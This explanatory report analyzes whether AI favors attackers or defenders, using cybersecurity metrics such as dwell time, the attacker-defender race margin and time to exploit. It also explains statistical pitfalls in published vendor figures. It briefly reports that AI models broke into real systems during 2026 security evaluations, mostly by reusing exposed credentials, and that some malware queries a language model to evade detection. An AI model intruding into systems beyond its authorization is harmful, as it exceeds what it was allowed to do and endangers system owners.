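# Measuring whether AI favors attackers or defenders in cybersecurity, fraud and disinformation

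## What would it mean for attackers or defenders to be winning?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from military studies, describes how much attackers can achieve for a given effort relative to what defenders can prevent for theirs. Robert Jervis, the political scientist whose 1978 article started the theory, used it to explain conflict between states. He argued that where attacking is easy, states feel more threatened by one another and have more reason to strike first. Researchers have since applied the idea to hacking, and lately to artificial intelligence (AI), because attackers and defenders can both use AI. Criminals can use it to find flaws in software and write scam messages, while security teams use it to find those flaws first and banks use it to spot suspicious payments. Propagandists can use it to generate false images, and social media companies can use it to moderate content.

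Sources differ on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in the blog post *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. Two months later Galina Antova, who runs the security startup Kai, predicted that AI could give defenders a "permanent advantage" within 12 to 18 months (Alspach, *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*, 2026). Kai sells automated defense, so Antova has a stake in that forecast. Experts convened by the National Academies, a US scientific body, expected AI to help attackers in the near term and perhaps defenders later (*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity*, 2026). They added that no widely accepted framework exists for measuring what AI can do in cyberattacks.

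People use "winning" to mean at least five things: spending less than the other side, succeeding in a larger share of attempts, moving faster, causing more total harm (or suffering less), and gaining ground compared with last year. The same side can be ahead on one of these measures and behind on another.

### Winning as a matter of cost

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) defines the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If an army must spend $3 million to overrun a neighbor that has spent $1 million on defense, the ratio is 3:1 and the defender has the advantage. For cyberattacks, the equivalent ratio is how many dollars an attacker must spend on hacking to get past each dollar spent on security.

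But the prices are very uncertain. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, mentions estimates of the cost of offensive operations that vary by a factor of about a million.

A cost ratio also leaves out what each side stands to gain. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, therefore weighs benefit minus cost for each side. Her test case is Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment machines. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, because they needed detailed knowledge of the machinery, which engineers don't generally keep on computers, and it set the Iranian program back by less than three months. Cost alone would therefore favor defense. But both sides valued the nuclear program far above anything they spent, so the expense did not deter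 the attack. Slayton concludes that one can speak of a balance only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries.

### When both sides become more capable

Better AI tools help both attackers and defenders find more software flaws per hour. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) uses a small mathematical model to show that equal gains for the two sides need not cancel out.

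Suppose a program contains 10 undiscovered flaws. The attacker and the defender each search at random, and one unit of effort turns up one flaw on average. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed. If N is the number of flaws, A the attacker's effort and D the defender's (neither above N), the attacker can expect to end up with this many usable flaws:

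A × (N − D) / N

When both sides raise their effort equally, the number of usable flaws the attacker ends up with first rises and then falls. It is 0.9 at 1 unit of effort each, 1.6 at 2 units and 2.5 at 5 units, then drops to 1.6 at 8 units and zero at 10. At low effort, two parties searching at random rarely find the same flaw, so most of what the attacker finds stays open. As effort grows, the defender eventually finds nearly everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling.

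The cost ratio also changes with the defender's spending, so a figure such as 3:1 that holds at one level may be wrong at another. Suppose a unit of effort costs either side a dollar. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker must spend about 63 cents for each dollar the defender spends when the defender puts in 2 units, 40 cents at 5 units, and $1.11 at 9 units.

The model's assumptions don't hold for real software. Programmers keep adding new flaws, so defenders take longer to find them all. But attackers and defenders may find more of the same flaws once they use similar AI tools, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculated that this overlap favors defenders. They judged the short-run effect of automated flaw-finding to be ambiguous, and the model doesn't establish which side of the peak today's software is on.

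The model also assumes that defenders respond. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, object that many firms don't. They cite UK government figures showing that only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. In the model, such a firm has a D close to zero, where the attacker keeps nearly every flaw it finds, while a large technology company may be past the peak. AI could then favor attackers at the first firm and defenders at the second, and an average across the two would not describe either one.

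### Level and direction

Partly for these reasons, several scholars have stopped asking who is ahead. Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders, and found no single answer to what AI will do to them all. He asks the more useful question of whether AI shifts the balance, since governments would want to push it toward defense wherever it started. Huntley and Shives, in *The Offense-Defense Balance in Cyberspace*, likewise call the question of which side "dominates" too simple. A shift can also be easier to measure. A count that misses half of all attacks understates the total, but it still tracks the trend if it misses half every year.

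Analysts can miss a large shift in the balance between attack and defense. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, point out that before the First World War most analysts failed to see that machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted the balance far toward defense.

*Are Cyber Defenders Winning?* (Healey and Jain, 2025) defines winning for defenders as a lasting shift of advantages away from attackers. It also quotes the security expert Rick Howard, who defines winning as a lower probability that any organization suffers a material cyber incident in a given year. The two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions, as they did with Healey and Jain's own indicators, where intruders seemed to face harder work but the damage stayed high.

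### From attempts to harm

Howard's definition concerns harm, which is what most people care about in the end. Total harm is the product of three factors:

harm = attempts × success rate × loss per success

The attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of attempts, under stated conditions. The number of successful attacks can rise even when the success rate or the number of attempts falls, if the other rises enough.

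Suppose an email filter blocks 99.0% of scam messages, and every message that gets through counts as a success for the criminals. If they send 1 million, 10,000 get through. If the filter's maker then raises the block rate to 99.5% while the criminals raise their output to 3 million, 15,000 get through. The maker can truthfully advertise that it has halved the failure rate and that the filter stops three times as many scams as before (2,985,000 against 990,000). But successes have risen by half, and so has the harm if the average loss per success stays the same. The filter would have had to block about 99.67% of messages to keep successes at 10,000.

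Murphy and Stone assume that a criminal launches an attack when the expected return exceeds the cost. Skilled people have been scarce, so attackers have left many badly protected firms alone. AI that does part of the work lowers the cost of each extra attempt and makes more of these firms worth attacking, which is why attempts might triple.

How the balance shifted in the filter example depends on what the extra messages cost. If the criminals sent 3 million for the price they used to pay for 1 million, each dollar buys them 50% more successes, and the balance moved toward offense despite the better filter. If they paid three times as much, each dollar buys half as many successes as before, so the balance moved toward defense even though there are 5,000 more successes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that harms become less likely and less severe as the balance shifts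 toward defense, but that holds only if attackers don't put in enough extra effort to make up the difference.

Speed matters because it affects these factors. A company that notices intruders after five days instead of ten limits its loss if the thieves need a week to find the valuable files, but gains very little if they need only an afternoon. The formula also leaves out some of the burdens that strong attackers impose, such as the frustration of remembering thirty passwords, which Lohn mentions.

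### Reading the numbers

A denominator is the total that events are counted against, such as all attempts, firms or payments. A change in who makes up that total can look like progress. Suppose the filter has not improved. The original criminals still send 1 million messages, and 10,000 still get through. Newcomers with cheap AI tools send another 2 million clumsier messages, of which the filter misses only 0.25%, or 5,000. In total, 15,000 of 3 million messages get through, a block rate of 99.5%. These figures are the same as for the improved filter, but here the only change is that less competent attackers joined in.

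Averages can also mislead. The median is the middle value in an ordered list, and the mean is the sum divided by the count. If a company's security team detects five intrusions after 1, 3, 5, 11 and 400 days, the median is 5 days and the mean is 84. The median describes the typical case well but doesn't show that one intruder stayed for more than a year. It can also fall without any improvement. If the team catches four more intrusions after one day each, the median drops to 1, although nobody caught the original five any sooner. For losses, the mean belongs in the harm formula, because the number of successes times the mean loss gives the total. Using the median instead can greatly underestimate the total when a few victims lose enormous amounts.

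Selection means that the cases in a dataset differ systematically from the cases outside it. In security, this happens mainly because people can count only the attacks that somebody detected. If defenders notice 40 of 100 intrusions one year and 80 of 100 the next, reported incidents double while the number of intrusions stays the same. Healey and Jain give the example of zero-days, which are software flaws that attackers were already using when the maker disclosed or patched them. Google observed 97 zero-days in 2023, over 50% more than in 2022. Attackers may have become more inventive, or defenders may have become better at catching them. Healey and Jain also raise the possibility that firms now patch known flaws so quickly that attackers have to use new ones, which would be good news for defenders.

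The last distinction is between AI being used in an attack and AI improving the attack. AI uplift is the extra success, speed or scale that an actor gains from using AI. An investigator who finds AI-written text in 80 of 100 scam emails has shown that criminals use AI. If the same criminals would have robbed as many people with their old templates, the uplift in success is zero, though they may have saved time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real-world systems during security evaluations, in most cases by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The models did break in, but a person could have used the same credentials, so in those cases AI probably saved only labor and time. To measure uplift, researchers need to compare similar attackers with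 and without the tool, preferably assigning it at random.

AI gives defenders uplift too, and the balance depends on which side gets more. Chismon argues, as Martin recounts it, that attackers do, because automated tools work best with a clear signal of success. An attacker has one because a break-in either works or fails, but a defender often doesn't, and a bad patch can knock out the system it should protect. Evidence up to September 2026 did not yet show this advantage. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned about AI in June, and observers had not seen a comparable rise in attacks. AI may have given attackers little uplift so far, better patching may have offset it, or many attacks may not yet have come to light.

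### What counts as an attack

One AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another, as Corsi, Kilian and Mallah observe in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The domains are also hard to compare because the terms in the harm formula mean different things in each.

| Domain | Attempt | Success | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | A malicious email, a login with a stolen password, an attack on a software flaw | Access to a system, or the theft or disruption that follows | The defender notices the intruder, or the intruder sends a ransom note |
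| Fraud | A scam call or message, a payment with a stolen card | Money leaves the victim's account | The bank flags the payment, or the victim reports it |
| Disinformation | A false post, or a network of fake accounts | Disputed: views, changed beliefs or changed behavior | A platform or researcher links the accounts to a campaign |

Fraud has the clearest units. Losses are amounts of money, and banks know how many payments they process, so that number can serve as the denominator. Even so, the measured success rate depends on the kind of fraud. In unauthorized fraud, a criminal takes money without the victim's consent, and the victim usually has good reason to report it. In authorized payment fraud, the criminal tricks the victim into making the payment, and some victims never realize they were tricked or are too ashamed to report it.

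In cybersecurity, nobody knows how many attacks are attempted across the internet, and a successful theft can go unnoticed for months because copying files leaves the originals in place. For disinformation, there isn't even agreement on what counts as success. A fabricated video that a million people see without changing their minds would count as a success if researchers measure views, but not if they measure beliefs.

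## Are intruders being caught faster?

Dwell time is the number of days an intruder spends inside a network before the defender notices. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that organizations hire to investigate break-ins, measured a median of 416 days in 2011 and 14 days in 2025. The drop is partly a real improvement and partly the result of a change in the kind of attack. Two weeks is also far too slow against thieves who need only hours.

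### Dating an intrusion

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) measures dwell time from the "first evidence of compromise". Investigators usually arrive after somebody has noticed a problem, so they have to work backward through the surviving records. Suppose a security team gets an alert on March 20 about malicious software on a server. The server's records show that someone installed it on March 16 from an employee's account. Login records show that someone first used that account from an unfamiliar address on March 8, and the employee's mailbox holds a fake password-reset message from March 6. The investigators date the intrusion to March 6 and record a dwell time of 14 days.

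If the company had kept its login records for only a week, investigators might have traced the intrusion back only to March 16 and recorded a dwell time of four days. Poor record-keeping can therefore make defenders look faster than they are. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases that the British security company handled between November 2024 and October 2025, and missing logs were among its most common findings. The number of cases in which a company had not kept its logs long enough doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep them for only seven days or 24 hours by default. Some intruders also delete logs.

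An intrusion's starting point can be unclear even when the records are complete. A criminal may steal a password in January and sell it to someone who first logs in with it in June. The time to detection is then five months longer if counted from the theft rather than the login.

### Mandiant's series

Mandiant reports medians, and its individual cases in 2017 ranged from under a week to more than 2,000 days. The table shows selected years, some of which ran from October to September.

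| Year | Median dwell time (days) | Victims that detected the intrusion themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – |
| 2015 | 146 | – |
| 2017 | 101 | 62% |
| 2019 | 56 | 47% |
| 2020 | 24 | 59% |
| 2022 | 16 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 52% |

The median fell steeply until 2023 and has risen a little since. The share of victims that noticed the intrusion themselves has no such trend. It was higher in 2017, when the median was 101 days, than in any later year in the table. Mandiant presents the 52% for 2025 as progress, and it is higher than the 2024 share, but the share was 59% in 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. Mandiant has also warned that its clients aren't typical on this measure, because a company that missed an intrusion is less likely to trust itself to investigate it and so more likely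 to hire outsiders.

How long an intruder stays varies with who reveals the intrusion. *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) reports that the median stay in 2024 was 10 days when victims found the intrusion themselves, 26 days when an outsider such as the police told them, and 5 days when the attackers contacted them.

The rise to 14 days in 2025 came mainly from long cases. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), the median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false identities to earn money for their government. The category of "intrusion" has become broad enough to include these workers, even though their employers give them their logins. Their dwell time is roughly how long they keep the job.

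Mandiant has given two explanations for the rise. Its report says the rise probably reflects the number of espionage and IT-worker cases, while Kutscher (2026), in the company's blog post on the same data, *M-Trends 2026*, says it probably reflects attackers' growing skill at evading defenses. If the first explanation is right, defenders may be as quick as before but have harder cases. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups Mandiant observed in 2025, up from 8%, which fits the first explanation, although that share counts groups rather than intrusions.

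### Ransomware and the mix effect

Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment for unlocking them, which means they have to tell the victim about the attack. In 2025, victims first learned of the attack from the criminals in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases. The measured time to detection ends at that point, just as it would if a security team had caught them, even though the attack has already succeeded.

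More ransomware therefore shortens the median even if defenders don't improve. Suppose an investigation firm handles 100 cases in the first year and 200 in the second, and that every ransomware case lasts 5 days and every other case lasts 60.

| | Ransomware cases (5 days each) | Other cases (60 days each) | Ransomware share | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 20 | 80 | 20% | 60 days |
| Year 2 | 120 | 80 | 60% | 5 days |

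The median falls from 60 days to 5, though nobody caught either kind of intruder any sooner. There are as many slow intrusions as before and six times as many ransomware attacks, so the victims as a group are worse off. This is the mix effect, in which a combined figure changes because the shares of its parts change. If the police broke up the ransomware gangs in year 3 and the firm went back to 20 ransomware cases and 80 others, the median would return to 60 days and defenders would appear twelve times slower.

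Something like this happened in 2020, when the median fell from 56 days to 24. Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021) reports that ransomware rose from 14% of Mandiant's investigations to 25% that year, with a median of five days, compared with 45 days for everything else. The extra ransomware can't explain the whole drop, because the other cases got shorter too. Their median must have been somewhat above 56 days the year before. If ransomware had stayed at 14%, the overall median for 2020 would have been about 35 days, according to a rough interpolation that assumes nearly all ransomware cases lasted less than 24 days. On that estimate, the extra ransomware accounts for about a third of the drop.

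In 2023 Mandiant attributed the shorter dwell times to ransomware. Ransomware's share of cases had grown from 18% to 23%, and its median dwell time had dropped from nine days to five. Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024) attributes the improvement in detection to slightly more help from the attackers.

Median dwell time can fall while victims take longer to find intruders. Between 2020 and 2021, the overall median fell from 24 days to 21, but the median for intrusions that victims found themselves rose from 12 days to 18, according to SecurityWeek's *Attacker Dwell Times Down, But No Consistent Correlation to Breach Impact*. The median for intrusions reported by outsiders fell from 73 days to 28, and Mandiant counted a ransom note as a report from an outsider.

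Still, ransomware can't explain most of the long decline. Excluding ransomware cases, Mandiant's median dwell time in 2020 was 45 days, about a ninth of the 2011 figure. Healey and Jain also found that the fall since 2011 remains after controlling for ransomware. They add that Verizon and Secureworks, using different data, also report large falls, while IBM reports a much smaller one.

### Other companies, other clients

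Sophos publishes the other detailed series, which was affected by a change in its mix of clients rather than attackers. The median halved from four days to two in its 2024 cases, and Sophos (2025) attributes this largely to adding customers whose networks its staff monitor around the clock. Among organizations that called Sophos only after something had gone wrong, the median stayed at four days for ransomware and was 11.5 days for other intrusions. In the monitored networks, it was three days for ransomware and one day for other intrusions.

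Monitored customers are probably more careful to begin with, so the difference between the two groups doesn't measure the effect of monitoring. But each group's figures can be compared from year to year. Among the organizations that called for help, the median for intrusions other than ransomware fell from 11.5 days to six the following year. That is better evidence of whether detection is getting faster than the combined median, which rose from two days to three.

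Sophos and Mandiant sometimes disagree on whether dwell time is rising or falling. In 2021, Mandiant's median fell from 24 days to 21, while Sophos' rose from 11 to 15, according to Sophos' *Attacker Dwell Time Increased by 36 Percent* (2022). The two companies have different clients. Ransomware made up 70% of Sophos' investigations in 2023, according to its *Active Adversary Report 1H 2024* (2024), against 23% of Mandiant's. In Sophos' latest data, 84% of cases come from organizations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Both companies also sell the services they credit with shortening dwell time.

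### Intrusions that surface late

Dwell time can be measured only once someone has found the intruder. Annual statistics count an intrusion in the year when someone investigates it, so a spy who enters in 2025 and stays undetected for three years will first appear in the figures for 2028. The 2025 median therefore includes some intrusions that began long before 2025 and leaves out those that nobody had found yet.

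Better detection can therefore raise the median dwell time. In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, it rose from 106 days to 175 in 2017. Mandiant attributed the rise to police forces notifying more victims and uncovering old intrusions. In Security Intelligence's *Nearly Half of Organizations Targeted Again Within a Year*, Mandiant's Stuart McKenzie calls the discovery of such attacks "obviously a positive development" that nevertheless raises the median.

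The median time to detection can also fall when defenders get worse at finding intruders. Suppose five intruders stay for 3, 5, 10, 100 and 300 days before defenders find them, for a median of 10 days. If the last two become so good at hiding that defenders never find them, the median of the remaining three drops to 5 days.

Investigators find some of these intruders by luck. Scott Runnells of Mandiant told SecurityWeek that clients sometimes call about a noisy cryptocurrency-mining program, and his colleagues then find a second, quieter intruder in the same network. Quiet intruders often hide on devices such as routers and remote-access gateways, which can't run ordinary security software. Some get in through flaws that have no patch yet. Mandiant estimates that attackers in 2025 exploited flaws an average of seven days before a patch came out. In cases involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden program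 that gives attackers continued access to such devices, the average dwell time was 393 days. Many organizations keep logs for only 90 days, too short a period to discover how those intruders got in.

### The race against the attacker's clock

Catching an intruder sooner helps only if it happens before the intruder has finished. The race margin expresses this:

race margin = time to objective − (time to detect + time to contain)

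The defender wins by detecting and containing the intruder before the intruder reaches an objective, such as copying the customer database or encrypting the servers. Containing the intruder means locking the stolen accounts and cutting off the infected machines. Dwell time measures only how long the intruder goes undetected.

*M-Trends 2024* (Kutscher, 2024) reports that Mandiant's red teams, who attack clients' networks with permission to test them, needed five to seven days on average to reach their goals in 2023. Mandiant's median time to detect an intruder that year was 10 days, down from 16 the year before. Even if defenders could have contained intruders instantly, detection at the median would have come three to five days too late to stop an attacker as fast as the red teams. The improvement from 16 days to 10 would have made no difference against such an attacker, but it would have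 helped against one who needed 12 days.

Sophos' figures show a much smaller gap between theft and detection. In its latest cases, thieves copied data out of the network about 79 hours after the attack began, and defenders noticed less than two hours later. To prevent the theft, a team that needs four hours to contain an intruder would have had to notice within 75 hours, about six hours sooner than it did, which looks achievable. But these cases include only successful thefts, so they can't be used to measure how often defenders stop one. The theft itself, or the encryption that followed, may also have alerted defenders, in which case the two-hour gap doesn't mean they nearly caught the thieves in time.

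The fastest attackers now leave defenders much less time to detect them. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) draws on more than 750 major incidents. In the fastest cases, attackers took 72 minutes from entry to data theft, four times faster than the year before, which implies nearly five hours then. If containment takes 30 minutes, the time left for detection falls from about 4 hours and 20 minutes to 42 minutes, so a fourfold increase in attack speed cuts detection time sixfold. The company's investigators often found that the logs had contained evidence of the attack, but the security team had to piece it together from several unconnected systems while the attack was under way.

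Attackers also choose when to race. In Sophos' data, criminals launched 88% of ransomware outside the victim's business hours, when containment presumably takes longest.

Breakout time covers only part of an attack, from first access until the intruder moves to another system in the network. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, put the average for criminal groups at 29 minutes in 2025, 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds. After a breakout, the defender can still prevent theft but has more machines to clean.

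Some criminal groups specialize in breaking into networks and pass the access on to others, who carry out the theft or ransomware attack. Mandiant found that the median time from the first group's entry to the second group's access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The drop reflects closer cooperation rather than faster work. The first group used to sell its access on underground markets, but now it often works directly with the second and installs that group's tools during the initial infection.

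This takes away the several hours defenders had before a minor infection could become more serious. Mandiant therefore advises security teams to treat routine malware alerts as urgent. But the 22 seconds don't measure how long attackers take to reach their objective. The second group can begin whenever it likes, and a defender could have a week to respond if that group waits that long.

Attackers who speed up their early steps haven't always stolen data sooner. In Sophos' cases, the median time until attackers first tried to get into Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions in many Windows networks, fell from 11 hours to 3.4, but the time until they stole data rose from 73 hours to 79. The fastest attackers in Palo Alto Networks' cases did steal data sooner. Both findings can be true if the fastest attackers have sped up more than typical ones.

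That possibility also makes it risky to calculate a race margin from published medians. Suppose that in three intrusions the attackers need 1, 5 and 30 days to reach their objective, and the defenders need 2, 6 and 3 days, respectively, to detect and contain them. The defenders lose the first two races by a day each and win only the third, yet the median times, five days for attackers and three for defenders, give a margin of two days in the defenders' favor. A proper test would record both times for every intrusion, including the ones that defenders stopped, and report the share with a positive margin.

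Even then, the answer depends on the attacker's objective. Sophos describes ransomware attacks in which defenders blocked the encryption but the attackers had already copied the data. Palo Alto Networks found that extortion by encryption declined 15% as more criminals skipped it in favor of data theft and disruption. A spy who reads a victim's email does some additional damage every day, so dwell time is a better guide to harm in espionage than in ransomware, where the damage may be done in an afternoon.

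### What AI has to do with it

Most of the fall in dwell time happened before today's generative AI existed. The median was down to 21 days by 2021, and it has risen since 2023, while both attackers and defenders were adopting AI. The rise doesn't show that AI helps attackers, though, since long-running espionage and North Korean job fraud can explain it.

Palo Alto Networks lists its 72-minute figure under the heading that AI is compressing the attack timeline, and reports seeing attackers use AI for reconnaissance, phishing and scripting. CrowdStrike's announcement puts the faster breakout time next to an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries using AI. Neither company compares the speed of intruders who used AI with that of similar intruders who didn't, so AI may not be the reason attacks got faster.

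Sophos' incident responders, by contrast, could verify only one use of generative AI by an attacker in the year's cases, a deepfake video that the target promptly reported. Sophos concedes that proving AI wrote a phishing email is nearly impossible, so the true number is surely higher. Mandiant has seen malware that queries a language model during an attack to avoid detection, but does not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI". It attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The speedup that Mandiant documents best, in the hand-off, has an explanation that doesn't involve AI.

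AI could also change dwell time in a misleading way. Sophos expects AI to let unskilled criminals launch more attacks and make more noise. Defenders would catch these criminals quickly. The median would then fall because the mix of intruders had changed, however well the skilled ones hide. If AI instead helps spies stay hidden, the first sign may be that cases are missing from the data, and the long intrusions will appear there only years later.

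All of these figures describe intrusions from 2025 or earlier, before AI models broke into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026. To measure how much AI speeds up intruders, investigators would also need to record which intruders used it.

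## Are software flaws exploited faster than they are patched?

Intruders often get in through a vulnerability, a software flaw that an attacker could use. Once a flaw becomes public, attackers can work out how to exploit it while defenders install the software maker's fix, called a patch. Time to exploit is the number of days from a flaw's disclosure to its first known use in an attack, and is negative if the attack came first.

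Attackers exploit some flaws before organizations can patch them, but organizations have time to patch others first. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from a company that sells data about exploited flaws, covers 495 flaws for which evidence of an attack first appeared in the first half of 2026. For 23% of them, attacks began on or before the day the flaw was published, so faster patching could not have prevented the first attack. For 61%, the first known attack came more than a month after publication, so an organization that installed every patch within a month would have been protected in time.

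Most of the drop in typical time to exploit claimed in 2026, from more than two years in 2018 to zero, comes from how researchers recorded and grouped the dates.

### Which dates count

A flaw's time to exploit depends on which dates you measure between. Suppose a researcher describes a flaw on a blog on March 1, the software maker releases a patch on March 5, and criminals first use the flaw on March 10. The flaw's record in CVE, a public register that numbers disclosed flaws, appears on March 20. On April 9, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) adds the flaw to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs).

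The time to exploit is 9 days counted from the blog post, 5 days from the patch, and −10 days from the CVE record. The negative figure makes the flaw look like a zero-day, although defenders had a patch five days before the first attack. An analyst who treats the CISA listing as the date of the attack gets 20 days from the CVE record.

Such errors happen often, according to *Zero Day Clock* (Jericho, 2026). CVE records don't include the date when a flaw first became public. For example, one record from 1999 covers a flaw in the email program Sendmail that became public in 1983. CISA publishes the date it listed a flaw, but not the date of the first attack. Jericho works on VulnDB, a commercial database that tracks eight dates for each flaw, and so has an interest in criticizing free data. But anyone can confirm that the public records lack the dates of first disclosure and first attack.

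The time defenders take to patch also depends on the starting date. If a company's scanner finds the flaw on March 25 and its staff finish patching on April 15, the repair took 21 days from detection but 41 days from the patch release.

### Three measures with one name

Mandiant's mean for 2025 is −7 days, meaning that on average attackers exploited a flaw seven days before its patch was released. Kutscher concludes that attackers now routinely strike before a patch exists, but the mean doesn't show how often that happens. If attackers exploit nine flaws 12 days after the patch and one flaw 182 days before it, the mean is about −7 days, even though they beat the patch only once in ten times. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) lists a Windows flaw that attackers did exploit 182 days before its disclosure.

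Means and medians often differ widely in this field. In October 2025 the security company Tenable found that exploited flaws took a mean of 50 days to reach CISA's catalog and a median of 10. In *The find-fix asymmetry*, xm4ch1ne (2026) traces Mandiant's time-to-exploit figures from 63 days in 2018–19 to 5 in 2023 and −7 in 2025, but wrongly treats them as medians.

VulnCheck reports that the median time from the publication of a CVE record to the earliest evidence of an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026.

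The most widely quoted figures come from the Zero Day Clock, a website created by Sergej Epp, security chief of the company Sysdig. According to its *Methodology*, the median time to exploit fell from 771 days for flaws from 2018 to 68 for 2021, 5.3 for 2023 and zero for 2025. The method has changed over time, and at one stage the site counted the first public demonstration code as an exploit, even if nobody had used it in an attack. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quoted a version with a 2021 median of 84 days instead of 68.

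| | Mandiant | VulnCheck | Zero Day Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Release of the patch | Publication of the CVE record | Publication of the CVE record |
| Clock stops | First known attack | Earliest evidence of an attack | Earliest date in KEV catalogs or, for some older flaws, of exploit code |
| Statistic | Mean | Median | Median |
| Change in days | 63 (2018–19) to −7 (2025) | 120 (2025) to 80 (first half of 2026) | 771 (2018) to 0 (2025) |

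VulnCheck and the Clock use much of the same data, but VulnCheck's latest median is 80 days and the Clock's is zero, mainly because they assign flaws to different years. If criminals first attack a 2019 flaw in 2026, VulnCheck includes the seven-year delay in its 2026 figure. The Clock groups flaws by the year in their CVE number, so it counts the delay under 2019. Its latest year can therefore include only flaws that were attacked quickly, while slower attacks are added to the figures for earlier years.

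The same choice explains why the two sources report different shares of zero-days, the flaws that attackers used by the day of publication. For 2025, the Clock's share is 54% of 483 flaws, or about 261, and VulnCheck's is 29% of 884, or about 256. The two sources found nearly the same number of zero-days but divided it by different totals.

### Attacks that have not happened yet

Grouping flaws by year of disclosure is reasonable, but it causes truncation bias when some groups have had less time to be attacked than others. Slow attacks on recent flaws have not happened yet, so the data for those flaws include only the quick ones.

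Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws 0, 10, 30, 60, 200, 400, 500, 700, 900 and 1,100 days after disclosure. The median delay is 300 days, halfway between the fifth and sixth values. A researcher who checks one year after disclosure sees only the first five exploited, with a median delay of 30 days. Now suppose the same ten delays recur every year, all the flaws are disclosed on January 1, and the researcher examines four years of flaws at the end of 2025.

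| Year of disclosure | Time observed | Exploited flaws seen | Median (days) | Share exploited on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 4 years | 10 | 300 | 10% |
| 2023 | 3 years | 9 | 200 | 11% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 8 | 130 | 13% |
| 2025 | 1 year | 5 | 30 | 20% |

The median appears to fall by 90% and the share of zero-days appears to double, even though attackers behaved the same way every year.

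The Clock's data have this problem. At the time of a May 2026 audit, the oldest flaws from 2025 had been public for only about 500 days, so the median for that year could not have been 771 days. The 2018 flaws had been public for more than seven years.

Recorded delays for the early years can be too long, because CISA's catalog started only in November 2021 and, as Jericho points out, hardly anyone kept such lists in 2018. If attackers used a flaw in July 2018, a month after its disclosure, but the earliest surviving date is its listing in November 2021, the recorded delay is more than 1,200 days instead of 30. The Clock partly corrects for this by using the dates of exploit code for older flaws. Any remaining error lengthens the early delays, while truncation shortens the recent ones, so both make the fall look steeper.

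Repeating the analysis on the European Union's vulnerability database doesn't solve this, because recent flaws in that database have also had less time to be attacked. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) uses the Clock's medians to argue that AI has overtaken the EU's product security law, and reports the same collapse in the EU database.

Truncation could explain a negative figure such as Mandiant's, because removing only long delays can turn a positive mean negative. If attackers exploit four flaws −50, 10, 20 and 600 days after their patches, the mean is 145 days. One year after the patches, the fourth attack hasn't happened, and the mean of the other three is about −7 days.

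To correct for this, VulnCheck gave every group the same amount of time by counting the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. It found about 200 in the first half of 2026, and the comparable figures were 196 for 2024 and 194 for 2025. By this measure, early attacks have not become more common. The count may still rise somewhat, because evidence of an attack often surfaces late.

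Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a speed-up that may be more reliable. Among severe flaws that were newly disclosed and had confirmed attacks, the median time from publication to CISA listing fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 in 2025. Both medians are so short because counting only new flaws leaves out slow attacks. But if Rapid7 followed the flaws for equally long in both years, this truncation doesn't explain the fall. CISA could still have become quicker at listing flaws. The number of such flaws also rose, from 71 to 146.

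### Why VulnCheck's median fell

VulnCheck's median includes every flaw newly found to be exploited in the period, whatever its age, so it isn't truncated in this way. But its fall from 120 days to 80 doesn't show that attackers got faster at exploiting new flaws either.

| First known attack | 2025 (884 flaws) | First half of 2026 (495 flaws) |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
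| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

Attackers exploited 38% of the flaws within a month in 2025 and 39% in the first half of 2026. Among flaws no more than a year old, that share fell from 60% to 55%. The median fell because older flaws made up less of the total, the same mix effect that ransomware had on dwell time.

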